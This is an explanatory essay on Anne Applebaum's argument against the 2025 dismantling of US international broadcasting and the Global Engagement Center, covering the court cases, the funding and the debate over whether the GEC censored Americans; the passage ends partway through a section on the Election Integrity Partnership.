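# Anne Applebaum on the 2025 dismantling of US counter-disinformation and international broadcasting

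## The agencies, the cuts of 2025 and what has been restored since

In *America Surrenders in the Global Information Wars*, an essay for The Atlantic, the historian Anne Applebaum (2025) argued that the United States was giving up its contest with Russia, China and Iran over what people in closed societies can read and hear. She cited the Trump administration's cuts to US international broadcasters and its closure of a State Department office that exposed foreign propaganda. The administration disputes this, saying that the office censored Americans and the broadcasters wasted public money. Judges and Congress have since pushed back against some of the cuts, but they have restored less than headlines about court victories might suggest.

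### What the agencies do

Most of the money at issue passes through the US Agency for Global Media (USAGM), a federal agency that runs Voice of America (VOA) and distributes congressional funds as grants to several other broadcasters with foreign audiences. JURIST's *US federal judge orders Voice of America broadcasting restored* (2026) recounts that the government set up VOA, the oldest of these broadcasters, in 1942 as a wartime counter-propaganda operation. Congress later wrote it into law as a global news service. The law requires VOA to report accurately and independently, an unusual demand for a government to make of its own broadcaster, and much of the later litigation stems from that requirement. Before the cuts, VOA worked in 49 languages and reached 362 million people, according to DW, Germany's foreign broadcaster.

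Unlike VOA, which brings news of America and the world to foreigners, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL) covers its listeners' own countries, in their own languages, where the local press is not free to do so. Radio Free Europe dates from 1950. The combined organisation now reports for audiences in Russia, Iran, Central Asia and Eastern Europe, sometimes on very local matters. One of Applebaum's examples is an 89-mile Siberian highway that takes 36 hours to drive.

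Radio Free Asia (RFA) does similar work for China, North Korea and other Asian countries with a controlled press. Its first broadcast, in Mandarin, reached listeners in Beijing on 29 September 1996 (Radio Free Asia, 2026). Applebaum credits its Uyghur service with first telling the world about China's internment camps for the Uyghur minority.

The Open Technology Fund (OTF) does not broadcast. It pays for software that gets people past internet censorship, such as virtual private networks, which encrypt a user's traffic and send it to a server elsewhere so that the censor cannot see which site the user is visiting. Applebaum says that some 2 billion people a day use privacy tools with OTF support, a figure that presumably includes many people in free countries.

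The cuts affected these bodies differently because their legal forms differ. VOA's staff are federal employees. USAGM can put them on paid leave almost overnight, but to dismiss them it has to follow the civil service's formal layoff procedure, and they draw their salaries in the meantime. RFE/RL, RFA and the OTF are private non-profits that employ their own staff, so USAGM cannot lay those staff off. It can end the grant, and an organisation with no other large source of income then has to cut staff and programmes as its money runs out. About a thousand people at VOA were paid while not working, and the grantees went to court over whether they would receive the next instalment of their grants.

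The Global Engagement Center (GEC) was part of the State Department and ran no news service. It was set up before the 2016 election to counter online campaigns by terrorists and extremists. On 23 December 2016, President Obama signed the Countering Foreign Propaganda and Disinformation Act, which required the State Department to widen the centre's mission, and countering propaganda by foreign states became its main work. In *The Information State*, Jacob Siegel (2026) sees that law as the start of an information war against the American public. Until the centre closed, critics accused it of waging such a war.

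The GEC traced covert Russian and Chinese campaigns and published what it found, mostly about operations abroad. It also recruited allies. Just Security, an online journal of national-security law, describes a framework of 21 countries that agreed to counter such operations, and reports that the GEC was particularly active in Africa, where it worked with local governments. In *The Longest Suicide Note in American History*, a later Atlantic essay, Applebaum (2025) puts the number at two dozen, including Italy, Australia and Ivory Coast. Their governments signed memoranda with the United States to jointly expose deceptive online campaigns from Russia, China or Iran.

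Congressional Republicans refused to renew the GEC's funding in late 2024, and it closed that December, while Joe Biden was still president. The State Department moved the GEC's work to a smaller office, the Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference hub, or R/FIMI, which the Trump administration shut in 2025. Applebaum and the officials she criticises tend to call both offices the GEC.

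### The cuts of 2025

In January 2025 Trump removed six of the seven members of the International Broadcasting Advisory Board, a bipartisan panel that by law must approve the dismissal of VOA's head. The removals drew little notice at the time but later mattered a good deal in court. At the end of February Trump appointed Kari Lake as senior adviser to USAGM. Lake, a former local television anchor, had lost races for governor and senator in Arizona and, as Applebaum points out, had no experience in foreign broadcasting.

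On 14 March Trump signed an executive order that required USAGM and six other agencies to shrink to the minimum the law requires. Officials were to eliminate them "to the maximum extent consistent with applicable law", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Halt Voice of America Dismantling*. That qualification matters because Congress had written VOA's duties into statute, and Trump had signed a spending bill with hundreds of millions of dollars for USAGM at about the same time, as The Washington Times (2026) noted. Nobody had settled how small VOA could get and still perform those duties, and lawyers have argued about it ever since.

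The next day, USAGM put VOA's staff on leave and ended the grants to the private broadcasters. Applebaum writes that Lake sent home the entire VOA staff, but AP reports 1,042 of 1,147 employees. Contractors, who had no civil-service protection, lost their jobs. Some were foreign journalists on visas who had 30 days to leave the country.

The State Department closed R/FIMI on 16 April. Darren Beattie, then acting under secretary for public diplomacy, shaped that decision and later told Applebaum that he and his colleagues "were proud to spike the entire GEC". USAGM, which had first put staff on leave, sent layoff notices to 639 employees on 20 June. According to Applebaum, RFA's Uyghur reporting had largely stopped by the end of May. RFA's Cantonese service went off the air on 1 July, the anniversary of Hong Kong's handover to China.

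On 29 August, Lake issued another round of layoffs, which would have removed hundreds more jobs at VOA. The same day, State Department leaders told staff that the department was terminating the GEC's agreements with other countries, more than two dozen by Applebaum's count, on the ground that they infringed free speech. The agreements were the last working part of the GEC's programme and had outlasted both the centre and R/FIMI by some months.

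### The lawsuits and the money

VOA journalists led by Patsy Widakuswara sued within days of the shutdown. According to Democracy Forward, a legal group on the plaintiffs' side, a federal court in New York issued a temporary order against further dismantling on 28 March 2025. The case then moved to Washington. Michael Abramowitz, VOA's director, filed his own suit about a week after the journalists. Both cases came before Royce Lamberth, a district judge appointed by Ronald Reagan in 1987. RFE/RL also went to court, and in March Lamberth ordered the administration to keep it open.

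The early wins changed little for VOA. In April 2025 Lamberth granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to hold things in place until a court decides the case. On 1 May an appeals court put on hold the part that released the agency's funds. Staff could in theory return, but most spent the following year at home on full pay. On 28 August Lamberth held that Lake could not remove Abramowitz without a majority vote of the advisory board. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Blocks US Officials From Firing Voice of America Director* (2025) reports that the board had only one member left, the secretary of state, who holds a seat automatically. Lamberth also suspended the layoffs of 29 August.

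His two rulings of March 2026 went further. Early that month, in *Widakuswara v. Lake* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he held that Lake had unlawfully performed the duties of USAGM's acting chief executive. Her service violated the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which governs who may hold senior federal office, normally with the Senate's consent, and the Vacancies Act, which limits who may fill such a post temporarily. According to Democracy Forward, the ruling voided what Lake had done at the agency since March 2025, including the August layoffs.

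Then, on 17 March, Lamberth struck down the shutdown itself. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Orders Voice of America Employees and Broadcast Restored* (2026) reported that he ruled under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside an agency's decision if the agency had no reasoned basis for it. USAGM officials had signed a memorandum in March 2025 that defined the small operation they thought the law required, and Lamberth found that they had offered "nothing approaching a principled basis for their decision". He threw out the memorandum, ordered the 1,042 employees back to work by 23 March and gave the agency a week to produce a plan for resuming broadcasts. The order did nothing for the contractors, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which had filed briefs in support of the broadcasters.

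This order, which people usually mean when they say that a judge undid the cuts, did reverse them on paper. But the government appealed two days later, as CJR's *Unsilencing Voice of America* (2026) reported, and on 31 March the appeals court suspended the reinstatement requirement. Nearly 1,000 employees would stay on leave while the judges considered the case, according to Financial Radars' *Voice of America Journalists to Stay on Leave After All* (2026), relaying AP.

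The rest of the order still bound the agency, and by September Lamberth was losing patience. "Why have you refused to tell me what happened to the agency?" he asked the government's lawyers at a hearing on 15 September. Save VOA's *Timeline of the VOA shutdown*, which is maintained by campaigners on the staff's side of the dispute, records the exchange. Three days later he ordered USAGM to document its authority for running VOA at such a reduced level. He also asked how much of its money for the year the agency had spent.

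Congress had appropriated $653 million to USAGM for fiscal 2026, although the White House budget office had pushed hard to eliminate the broadcasters altogether. VOA's share fell from $260 million to $200 million, according to The Washington Times. The employees took the new money as proof that Congress had rejected the shutdown, while the administration pointed to the reduction as support for its own position. The employees' reading seems stronger, because a cut of less than a quarter in VOA's budget cannot by itself explain why the service has lost more than four-fifths of its languages.

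On 13 October the government changed its argument, telling the court that parts of the two VOA cases were moot because USAGM had changed its policies and operations and no longer relied on the 2025 memorandum. The filing included a letter of 1 July to a House subcommittee, which set out the agency's programme for the rest of the fiscal year and came with a list of posts the agency meant to fill, 17 of them at VOA. Save VOA complains that the letter does not explain how officials arrived at the smaller number of languages. Lawyers for the staff replied to the government on 9 November that it had not shown that the memorandum was permanently abandoned, and that USAGM was still failing to comply with the court.

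The next day, a three-judge panel in Washington upheld the 2025 ruling that USAGM could not fire Abramowitz without the advisory board's approval, as Keys (2026) reported in *Appeals court blocks Trump administration's firing of VOA director*. The Justice Department had argued that his case belonged before the Merit Systems Protection Board, the tribunal for ordinary federal employment disputes, and that the law protecting him was unconstitutional. Judge Nina Pillard rejected both arguments for the panel. She reasoned that the case fell outside ordinary employment law because Congress had meant the rule to safeguard VOA's journalism. She also found that the president keeps indirect control over the director, since he can remove members of the board and the board can remove the director. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America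 director, federal appeals court rules* (2026) called the decision the latest in a string of rulings against the administration.

That decision may not be final. In Reason's *Does the President's Removal Power Extend to the Voice of America?* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Adler observes that the board has no quorum, because six of its seven seats are empty, so for now nobody can dismiss Abramowitz. Adler doubts that control over a board that cannot act is meaningful control. He expects the administration to take the case to the Supreme Court, which has recently affirmed the president's power to remove most principal officers. Trump largely created the problem himself, since he emptied the seats and could nominate people to fill them. But new members need Senate confirmation, and the board's inability to act gives the government an argument.

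### The position in December 2026

In November, VOA was broadcasting in eight languages to a dozen countries at most, according to a court declaration that Keys cites. Before March 2025 it reached about 100 countries. Its main English website came back on 5 October after nearly 19 months, but it carries translations of stories from the surviving language services, and VOA has not resumed any broadcasts in English. Abramowitz was still on administrative leave when he won his appeal. At the start of October, 420 of his staff were also on leave, according to a Washington Post figure quoted in *Trump Tried to Dismantle Voice of America* (2026), a post on the link-sharing site Drudge Retort. The post also quotes Politico as reporting that the government is now paying to reinstate contracts it cancelled and to rehire people. The State Department's inspector general puts the cost of the leave alone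 at $3.2 million every two weeks, as Newhouse (2026) reported in *Cut first, measure later*.

RFE/RL is still publishing. On 24 October, for example, it carried a video report on Ukraine's satellite links, *After Starshield Disruptions, Zelenskyy Says Satellite Communications Now Fully Functional* (2026). RFA is weaker by its own account. Its anniversary statement of September 2026 describes a plan to rebuild its operations and newsroom, which suggests it had lost much of both. Tibetan broadcasts are among those not yet fully restored. On 6 November the International Campaign for Tibet, an advocacy group in Washington, called for the full restoration of the Tibetan services at both VOA and RFA, according to Tibetan Review's *Full restoration, strengthening urged for US-funded Tibetan broadcast services* (2026).

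The lawsuits and the appropriation concern only USAGM and its broadcasters. They have not reversed the State Department's closure of R/FIMI or the end of its agreements with other governments.

How much more of VOA returns may depend on who runs USAGM. Trump has nominated Sarah B. Rogers as its chief executive. According to Save VOA, Rogers seemed open to bringing back more language services at a confirmation hearing on 30 July but gave few specifics. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Readout* (2026) of its meeting on 1 December records that the committee backed Rogers by 12 votes to 9 and the nominee for ambassador to Somalia by 21 to 0. Rogers's nomination now goes to the full Senate.

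## Applebaum's argument that the cuts hand the field to autocracies

Applebaum published *America Surrenders in the Global Information Wars* in early September 2025, days after Lake's August layoffs and six months before Lamberth struck down the shutdown. She spends little time on Lake's complaint that the broadcasters waste money. Her subject is what happens in other countries when the United States stops talking to them. Applebaum does not number her premises, but in its strongest form the argument has six steps:

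1. China and Russia spend heavily to shape opinion outside their borders, and they have not stopped since Trump's election.
2. The United States cannot be neutral in this contest. If it withdraws, it helps the governments that censor.
3. Where American voices go silent, rival powers take over the space.
4. People with accurate news are harder to lead into war and readier to resist a dictator, so the United States is less safe when they lose it.
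5. The American programmes cost very little compared with the defence budget.
6. The cuts therefore amount to "unilateral disarmament": the United States gives up a cheap means of defence while its rivals keep theirs.

The foreign spending and the low cost are matters of fact. Whether rivals fill the gap is also a factual question, but in September 2025 Applebaum's answer was still largely a prediction. The claim that neutrality is impossible is a judgement. The claim that informed publics restrain their rulers is causal, and it is very hard to test in countries where nobody can poll freely.

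Applebaum's argument depends mostly on the claims that rivals will fill the gap and that informed publics restrain their governments. If no rival picks up the audience when a station closes, the United States loses some influence but its adversaries gain little. If better-informed Russians do not restrain the Kremlin, a larger audience for Russian state television may be regrettable without making Americans less safe.

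### The contest with the autocracies

In *The New Propaganda War* (May 2024), Applebaum explains why autocracies that already control their own media also try to influence everyone else's. She begins on 4 June 1989, when Poland held partly free elections and the Chinese Communist Party sent soldiers to clear Tiananmen Square. In her telling, the party's leaders concluded that killing and jailing dissidents was not enough and that they had to eliminate the ideas too. They built an elaborate system of online censorship, but people kept protesting, most strikingly against the pandemic lockdowns in 2022. The language of rights and accountability still appealed to people living under dictatorship. Autocrats responded by trying to discredit democracy itself, especially in the countries where it was strongest.

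Her best evidence for this is a 2013 internal Chinese memo, known as Document No. 9, which listed seven perils facing the party, including media independence and, first, "Western constitutional democracy". For Russia, she points to the Orange Revolution of 2004, when Ukrainians overturned an election rigged to install Putin's candidate. Putin has since treated civic protest anywhere as a foreign plot.

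The propaganda Applebaum describes promises very little. Soviet posters showed a bright future that people could compare with the poverty around them, which hurt the regime. Modern propaganda tells people that all governments are corrupt and that democracies are weak and chaotic, so there is nothing better to hope for. Applebaum cites a study of Russia's three main television channels between 2014 and 2017, which found that they carried negative news about Europe an average of 18 times a day.

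This is why she thinks neutrality is impossible. In a speech in Riyadh in 2025, Trump promised Middle Eastern monarchies that America would stop "giving you lectures on how to live". Applebaum says this made the administration sound neutral. But if Beijing and Moscow are telling people that no better system exists, a democracy that goes quiet leaves that claim unanswered, even if it only meant to stay out of other countries' affairs.

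That is a fairly modest claim about effects. She also makes a bolder claim about purpose, that Washington is changing its foreign policy in order to shield governments that censor and distort the news. To support this, she would need evidence of what officials intended. The cuts alone are not enough, since a government might close a broadcaster to save money or out of indifference.

She found better support three months later, when the White House published its National Security Strategy. In her December essay, Applebaum compared it with the strategy from Trump's first term, which had described a "geopolitical competition between free and repressive visions of world order". The new strategy mentions no such competition and disclaims any wish to impose democratic change on other nations, yet it proposes to "help Europe correct its current trajectory". She seems right that an administration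 planning to correct Europe is not neutral. Saying that the purpose is to protect censors is a further claim. The comparison also shows that she is not alone in seeing an ideological contest, because Trump's own officials saw one in 2017.

Some critics reject the idea altogether. A reply to one of her earlier essays, published in Responsible Statecraft (2022), called her division of the world into democracies and autocracies simplistic. It pointed out that engagement with authoritarian governments in Spain, Portugal, Brazil, Argentina and Chile had prepared the ground for workable democracies, and that the world needs China's cooperation on climate change. These are good reasons to be wary of talk of a war between two camps, but weaker reasons to close a radio station, since a government can negotiate with a regime while broadcasting to its people, as the United States did with the Soviet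 Union for decades.

In her 2024 essay, Applebaum cites estimates that China spends billions of dollars a year on foreign media operations. China's Xinhua news agency supplies stories and video to newspapers and broadcasters across Africa and Asia at low prices or sometimes for free. StarTimes, a satellite-television company with close ties to the Chinese government, has 13 million subscribers in more than 30 African countries and mixes news with kung-fu films and football. After Russia invaded Ukraine, some satellite networks dropped the Russian state channel RT, and StarTimes picked it up. The GEC, by contrast, had 125 employees and a budget of $61 million.

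Applebaum partly concedes that spending money on propaganda does not necessarily change minds. She writes that viewership of many Chinese-owned channels "remains low" and that their output can be dull. Her strongest example of success is the false story that the United States was running biological-weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Russian and Chinese officials promoted it in 2022, and in one poll a quarter of Americans believed it. But an American Twitter account and Fox News also spread the story, and a poll cannot separate their influence from Moscow's. Applebaum herself says that such campaigns would fail without local people who share their aims.

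### What audiences would lose

Applebaum gave the American broadcasters barely a sentence in the 2024 essay, complaining that they were not keeping up because neither their mandate nor their funding had changed much. By September 2025 she was defending their existence, mainly with examples of what listeners would not hear without them.

One of Applebaum's examples comes from Iran. After Israel and the United States bombed the country in June 2025, the Iranian government claimed to have captured an Israeli pilot. Listeners to Radio Farda, the US-funded Persian service, could learn that it had not. Saeid Golkar, a political scientist who follows Iranian social media, told Applebaum that the regime was telling Iranians they had won the war, and people without other sources heard little else. She adds that the Trump administration realized it was struggling to reach Iranians and scrambled to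 recall Persian-speaking VOA journalists it had just sent home. This is the most awkward of her examples for the administration, because officials who had called the service dispensable found within three months that they needed it.

The potholes in Applebaum's example of the Siberian highway don't matter to anyone in Washington, and a Russian state channel has no interest in showing them. Radio Liberty's reporters cover such things because they affect listeners' lives, and a listener who finds the report on the road accurate has some reason to believe the next one, about the war. The reports by RFA's Uyghur service on the internment camps informed the rest of the world, so their value did not depend on how many Uyghurs could listen.

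Applebaum's claim that other powers fill the gap fits her examples of VOA's work in third countries much better than her examples of the surrogate broadcasters, RFE/RL and RFA. In Thailand or Indonesia, where a local station can choose whose programmes to carry, a Chinese broadcaster can take over VOA's slot, and Applebaum cites reporting that this has happened. In Siberia and Xinjiang, the state already controls the airwaves. If RFE/RL or RFA stops broadcasting there, no competitor replaces it, and people lose the one source that contradicted the official account. The loss to a listener in Xinjiang may well be greater than the loss to one in Thailand or Indonesia.

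For those listeners, her case depends on the idea that informed publics restrain their rulers. She offers no study to support this, but she can point to the Cold War. In her June 2020 essay *The Voice of America Will Sound Like Trump*, also carried by Government Executive (2020), she wrote that Western broadcasting probably did more to undermine communist ideology than the entire US military. Millions of people tuned in to Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty, but they were also living through the failure of communist economies, so it is hard to say how much the broadcasts contributed. Russia since 2022 is a discouraging comparison, because RFE/RL has reported on the war in Ukraine throughout and the war has continued.

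Applebaum only briefly mentions a more direct way that journalism can help American security. Systema, RFE/RL's Russian investigative unit, had to halt some of its work on corruption and organised crime because of the cuts. Such work can help democratic governments find companies that are evading sanctions, even if Russians don't listen to RFE/RL or rise up.

The low cost is easier to establish. The $653 million that Congress gave USAGM for fiscal 2026 is less than a thousandth of what the United States spends on defence. Applebaum calls the programmes a bargain, and at that price they do not have to achieve much to be worth keeping. A sceptic could answer that even a small sum is wasted if it has no effect, so the argument from cost needs some evidence of results.

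She also quotes Margarita Simonyan, the editor-in-chief of RT, who called the news of the cuts "a holiday" for her colleagues, and Hu Xijin, the former editor of China's state-backed Global Times, who was pleased to see an "anti-China ideological fortress breached from within". Their delight shows that they regard the broadcasters as opponents. It is weaker evidence that the broadcasters were effective, since propagandists would presumably celebrate an American retreat even if they weren't.

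In interviews that summer, she tied the cuts more closely to the rest of US foreign policy. When Darcy (2025) asked her about VOA in *Applebaum on Autocracy*, she said the United States would "help Russia, China, Iran and others broadcast autocratic ideologies and lies" if the broadcasters did not survive. She said of Chinese international media, "They will simply take our place."

Later in August she told Bill Kristol, the conservative commentator and Trump critic, that the United States was taking apart a strategy towards Russia built up over a couple of decades. In Conversations with Bill Kristol's *Anne Applebaum on Ukraine, Europe, Trump, and the Danger of Authoritarianism* (2025), she first lists the attempt to defund RFE/RL, then the end of US money for other independent Russian media and the failure to update sanctions as Russia finds ways round them. She reasoned that these outlets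 can tell Russians the truth about the war and affect how they see it. Her argument makes the cuts look worse than they do as a budget item, because Washington was giving up several kinds of pressure on Moscow at once and, in her view, getting nothing in return.

### Capture and closure

Five years earlier, in an essay carried by Government Executive, Applebaum had expressed what looks like the opposite fear. The essay was about Michael Pack, a documentary-maker whom Trump had chosen to run USAGM. On 17 June 2020, within two weeks of his confirmation, Pack dismissed the heads of the broadcasting networks. He also froze spending and replaced the networks' bipartisan boards with six people, including himself. None of the new members had a background in international broadcasting. Applebaum compared this to the 2015 takeover of Polish state media, which she had watched. She wrote that nobody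 knew exactly why Pack had done it and set out several competing theories, including that the broadcasters would do less journalism and more messaging about America's greatness, and that Pack would build a "Trump TV" to help the president at home.

Robert Reilly, who was VOA's director in 2001 and 2002, replied to her in *The Globalist Borg Invents Another ‘Fascist’ to Hunt* (2020). He wrote that every administration brings in its own leaders, and that Pack had removed five people out of some 3,600. He also said that VOA's charter requires it to present US policies "clearly and effectively", and that the previous management had let its editorials fall from two a day to three in seven months. He added that the old part-time board had itself ended VOA broadcasts to Brazil, India, Russia and the Arab world.

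Reilly is right about the charter, and right that language services had closed before Trump. He says less about the replacement of all the boards at once, which was the more unusual step. He argues for a VOA that puts America's position more forcefully, and that argument doesn't support a VOA that is mostly off the air.

Applebaum's fears about the capture and closure of American stations both concern trust. In 2020 she argued that American broadcasting works only if audiences believe the journalists are independent. A captured station can still broadcast but loses its credibility, so a listener in Tehran has no American source worth believing, just as if the station had closed.

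The events of early 2025 also suggest that one followed from the other. Trump first picked Lake to lead VOA, and when that appointment stalled she went to USAGM as an adviser. Around the same time, according to CJR, the agency put the VOA journalist Steve Herman on "excused absence" during an inquiry that seemed to be about whether his social-media posts were too critical of Trump. That looks like an attempt at control. Lake then changed her mind about reform and, The Fulcrum recounts, came to call VOA unsalvageable and a "rotten fish". Ten months after the shutdown, Herman's *Potemkin Airwaves* called the return of some services under Lake a "hollow resurrection" and questioned her boast that they were effectively serving audiences in Iran and Venezuela.

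A reduced VOA run by political appointees revives the older fear. It also complicates her remedy, because money alone would not make a reopened language service independent. In 2020 she blamed Congress for leaving a powerless advisory board as the only check on USAGM's chief executive. The board has since gained a say over VOA's director, which is why Abramowitz could win in court.

### Motives and remedies

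Applebaum writes that no one had given the organisations a good-faith explanation for the cuts, and that "alternate theories abound". Some people think there is a plan to privatise VOA. Others think that officials such as Russell Vought, the White House budget director, do not believe in soft power, meaning influence through attraction and persuasion. She says that other officials admire Putin's government, and she quotes a 2021 post in which Beattie called NATO a greater threat to American liberty than Putin. Applebaum herself suggests that perhaps Beattie, Lake and the online activist Mike Benz share the dislike of independent journalists that Simonyan and Hu express.

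All of this is conjecture, but her main argument doesn't depend on it, since a gap in broadcasting has the same effect whatever caused it. Her bolder claim about protecting censors would be weaker without it. Officials mainly cited waste and censorship as reasons for the cuts, which she treats as pretexts.

She also has a personal stake, part of which she discloses in the essay. From 2016 to 2024 she sat, unpaid, on the board of the National Endowment for Democracy, which was founded in 1983 and makes small grants to groups abroad that monitor elections and counter authoritarian propaganda. The administration tried to cut its funding too, until a court ordered it to pay that year's money in full. She defends the endowment at some length against the charge that it is a CIA front. She recalls in *The Myth of the “Censorship Industrial Complex”* (2026) that Beattie put her on a list of people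 whose communications with the GEC he wanted to see. These ties give her first-hand knowledge of the field and good reason to resent the officials she writes about. Her reporting probably deserves more weight than her guesses about their characters.

Applebaum appeals to Congress, where she believes the broadcasters' supporters are still a majority. Every president from Truman to Biden backed them, including Trump in his first term, despite some of his appointees. She asks the House and Senate to restore the money and resist rescissions, which are presidential requests to cancel funds Congress has already approved. She writes that this would take "just the barest hint of bravery". Congress did provide most of the money for 2026, but that has so far brought back little of VOA.

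## Did the Global Engagement Center censor Americans?

The administration objected to the GEC mainly on free-speech grounds, so more money from Congress would not meet its objection. Officials said that the centre had a mandate to fight foreign propaganda but had used it against Americans. Whether the GEC censored Americans depends largely on what "censor" means. An official who threatens to punish a company unless it removes a lawful post is plainly violating the First Amendment. It is less clearly censorship to tip off researchers about a post, or to give a grant to a firm that also rates American newspapers, though either may be improper. Most of the evidence against the GEC concerns tips and grants.

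### The critics' case

The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, closed R/FIMI in April 2025. In his press release, quoted in Scherling's *The Downfall of the Global Engagement Center and Disappearing Guardrails Against Disinformation* (2025), he accused the office of working to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans". He expanded on the charge that day in *Rubio: To Protect Free Speech, The Censorship-Industrial Complex Must Be Dismantled* (2025), published in The Federalist, a conservative news site. In his account, the office began by answering Al Qaeda's messaging, then acquired a mandate wide enough to reach American politics. He put much of the blame on Richard Stengel, an Obama appointee who oversaw the centre and later wrote that Trump used "much the same scare tactics as ISIS".

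Rubio's specific charges mostly concern 2020. The GEC issued a report that blamed a Russian disinformation apparatus for speculation that the coronavirus was an engineered weapon or came from research in Wuhan. According to Rubio, it also sent social media companies lists of thousands of accounts for "review". He said the GEC considered these accounts vectors of foreign propaganda, in some cases only because they had shared certain articles or followed certain users. He also said it was an enthusiastic member of the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP), a research group that tracked rumours about the 2020 election, and funded at least one of the four organisations behind the group.

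His conclusion goes further than any of these charges. He wrote that the trouble with officials choosing people to police disinformation was "that they were picking anybody to do this at all", not that they had picked the wrong people. On that view, even a perfectly run GEC would have been illegitimate.

Jacob Siegel had already offered a theory to support the charges in *A Guide to Understanding the Hoax of the Century* (2023), an essay he submitted to a Senate committee that May. He called the GEC the government's lead counter-disinformation agency and argued that an information war by its nature destroys the boundary between foreign and domestic. His best evidence is a complaint from Michael Lumpkin, who ran the centre in 2016. Lumpkin called the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits the data the government may collect on citizens, out of date. He said he could not tell a Tunisian in the United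 States from an American in Tunisia, and that more access to personal data would let him target messages better. Siegel also quotes a 2018 GEC document that called for help from technology firms, universities and non-profits. Siegel expected artificial intelligence to automate the next stage of the censorship.

Lumpkin's remark shows an official frustrated by a law that protects Americans, and critics were right to worry about it, but it isn't evidence that the centre got anyone's posts removed. Siegel's most dramatic example is Hamilton 68, a dashboard that presented ordinary American accounts as part of a Russian operation, but a separate group created it.

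The Federalist's *UK Media Are Very Mad At Darren Beattie* alleges that the GEC targeted Americans who were then banned or muted online, including the site's editor-in-chief, Mollie Hemingway, and its chief executive, Sean Davis. The article doesn't identify any post, date or request to a platform. It also speculates that anyone Facebook ever suspended over a political meme "may have felt the long arm of the GEC".

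### The grants and the Daily Wire lawsuit

Rubio chose The Federalist because the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a British organisation that scores news sites for advertisers, had put it on a list of the ten "riskiest" American outlets. The Washington Examiner's *Disinformation Inc* names the Daily Wire, the New York Post and Reason among the others, and describes all ten as right-leaning. The GEC had given GDI $100,000 through an intermediary, Park Advisers.

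The State Department (2023) told Senator Charles Grassley in a letter that this money did not pay for the list. GDI won the money in 2021 at the U.S.-Paris Tech Challenge, a technology competition, to apply its method in East Asia and Europe for three months. The work covered Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Russian and Ukrainian, and the terms allowed no other use.

The other rating company in the dispute is NewsGuard, which scores websites for reliability. Rubio described it as a recipient of State Department money, but the payment that critics have traced most precisely came from the Pentagon. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that campaigns against online censorship, reports that a Pentagon unit awarded NewsGuard $25,000 in November 2020 to spend four months helping the GEC and US Cyber Command understand foreign disinformation. The Air Force awarded the company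 a further $749,387 in 2021.

Critics have a stronger case when they object to the GEC's promotion of private companies than when they claim that Washington bought the ratings. After a 14-month investigation, the Republican-led House Committee on Small Business (2024) found that the GEC "circumvented its strict international mandate" by funding young companies and then promoting them to private customers who could use their products in the United States. The GEC ran Disinfo Cloud, an online directory of such products that included NewsGuard. The GEC was not allowed to rate American newspapers, so it probably should not have advertised a company that does, even if it paid only for the company's foreign work.

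The Daily Wire, The Federalist and the state of Texas sued over this in 2023. They acknowledged NewsGuard's statement that none of its State Department money went into its ratings of domestic publications, but argued that support for one part of a company helps the rest. The government replied that the GEC had never funded or promoted technology aimed at Americans. The judge refused to dismiss the case and let the plaintiffs seek evidence, but he had not ruled on their claims when Trump's Justice Department settled in April 2026.

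The judge signed the settlement as a *Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, 2026), which runs until 31 January 2036. It bars the State Department from using, recommending, funding or promoting tools meant to suppress, demonetise, downgrade or fact-check the protected speech of Americans or American news outlets. The department must send the media plaintiffs a yearly letter confirming its compliance and train its staff on the First Amendment in 2030 and 2035. It must also seek the removal of the Disinfo Cloud account on X and of some media-literacy videos it funded that, in the decree's wording, "specifically labeled Media Plaintiffs unreliable". Of everything in the decree, these videos come closest to direct, publicly funded disparagement of American publications.

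The exceptions are broad. Officials may still criticise speech in their own voice, use tools internally to identify foreign threats, and work with foreign governments against those threats. Publishing reports on Russian and Chinese campaigns would still be lawful. It seems that agreements like those the department cancelled in August 2025 would be lawful too.

The Justice Department's press release presented the settlement as "righting the historic wrong" done to Americans and referred to "the unlawful practices at issue", but no court had found the practices unlawful. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher and a main target of the censorship theory, makes this point in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* (2026). She argues that a defendant normally settles because it fears losing, whereas this one had come to accept the plaintiffs'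 account. That seems right, and it makes the decree poor evidence of what the GEC did.

### Applebaum's answer

Applebaum wrote in September 2025 that the centre "never played any role inside the United States" and had never wanted one. She stressed that it worked through publicity. When the State Department cancelled the foreign agreements, it told staff in a cable that "the best way to counter disinformation is free speech". Applebaum replied that the centre was itself a vehicle for free speech, since it added information and left readers to judge. She also quoted a former official who could not see how the department's argument was consistent with shutting down American broadcasters.

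Applebaum thinks only the foreign governments running covert campaigns gained from the closure. Her main evidence comes from the office's last weeks, when staff were preparing to expose a Chinese information operation in Europe and other regions. Three people familiar with the plan told her that colleagues presented it to Darren Beattie, the acting under secretary, and that he stopped the work. She did not name them, because they feared for current and former colleagues, and she gave no details of the operation.

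Beattie did not deny it. He said he was proud to have spiked the whole GEC, rather than "a single plan", which reads more like an admission than a rebuttal. He added that the administration preferred "telling the truth to our adversaries" to censoring its own citizens. As Applebaum pointed out, he did not explain how naming a Chinese campaign in Europe would have restricted any American's speech. Her claim that the GEC worked only abroad is easier to dispute.

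### Fifteen tips about the 2020 election

The Stanford Internet Observatory and three other research organisations ran the EIP. Its analysts, mostly Stanford undergraduates, opened a case file, called a "ticket", for each rumour about voting or the result. They took tips from state and local election officials, civil society groups and the GEC, and invited both political parties to submit tips. When a post seemed to break a platform's rules, they sometimes alerted the platform.

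DiResta helped lead the project, and its critics have subpoenaed her, sued her and, by her account, caused her to lose a job. She therefore has a stake in the figures she gives in *The "GEC Files" Don't Show a Censorship Operation* (2026). But a House Judiciary subcommittee under Jim Jordan, one of the project's fiercest critics, published the GEC's tickets in November 2023, so anyone can check her count.

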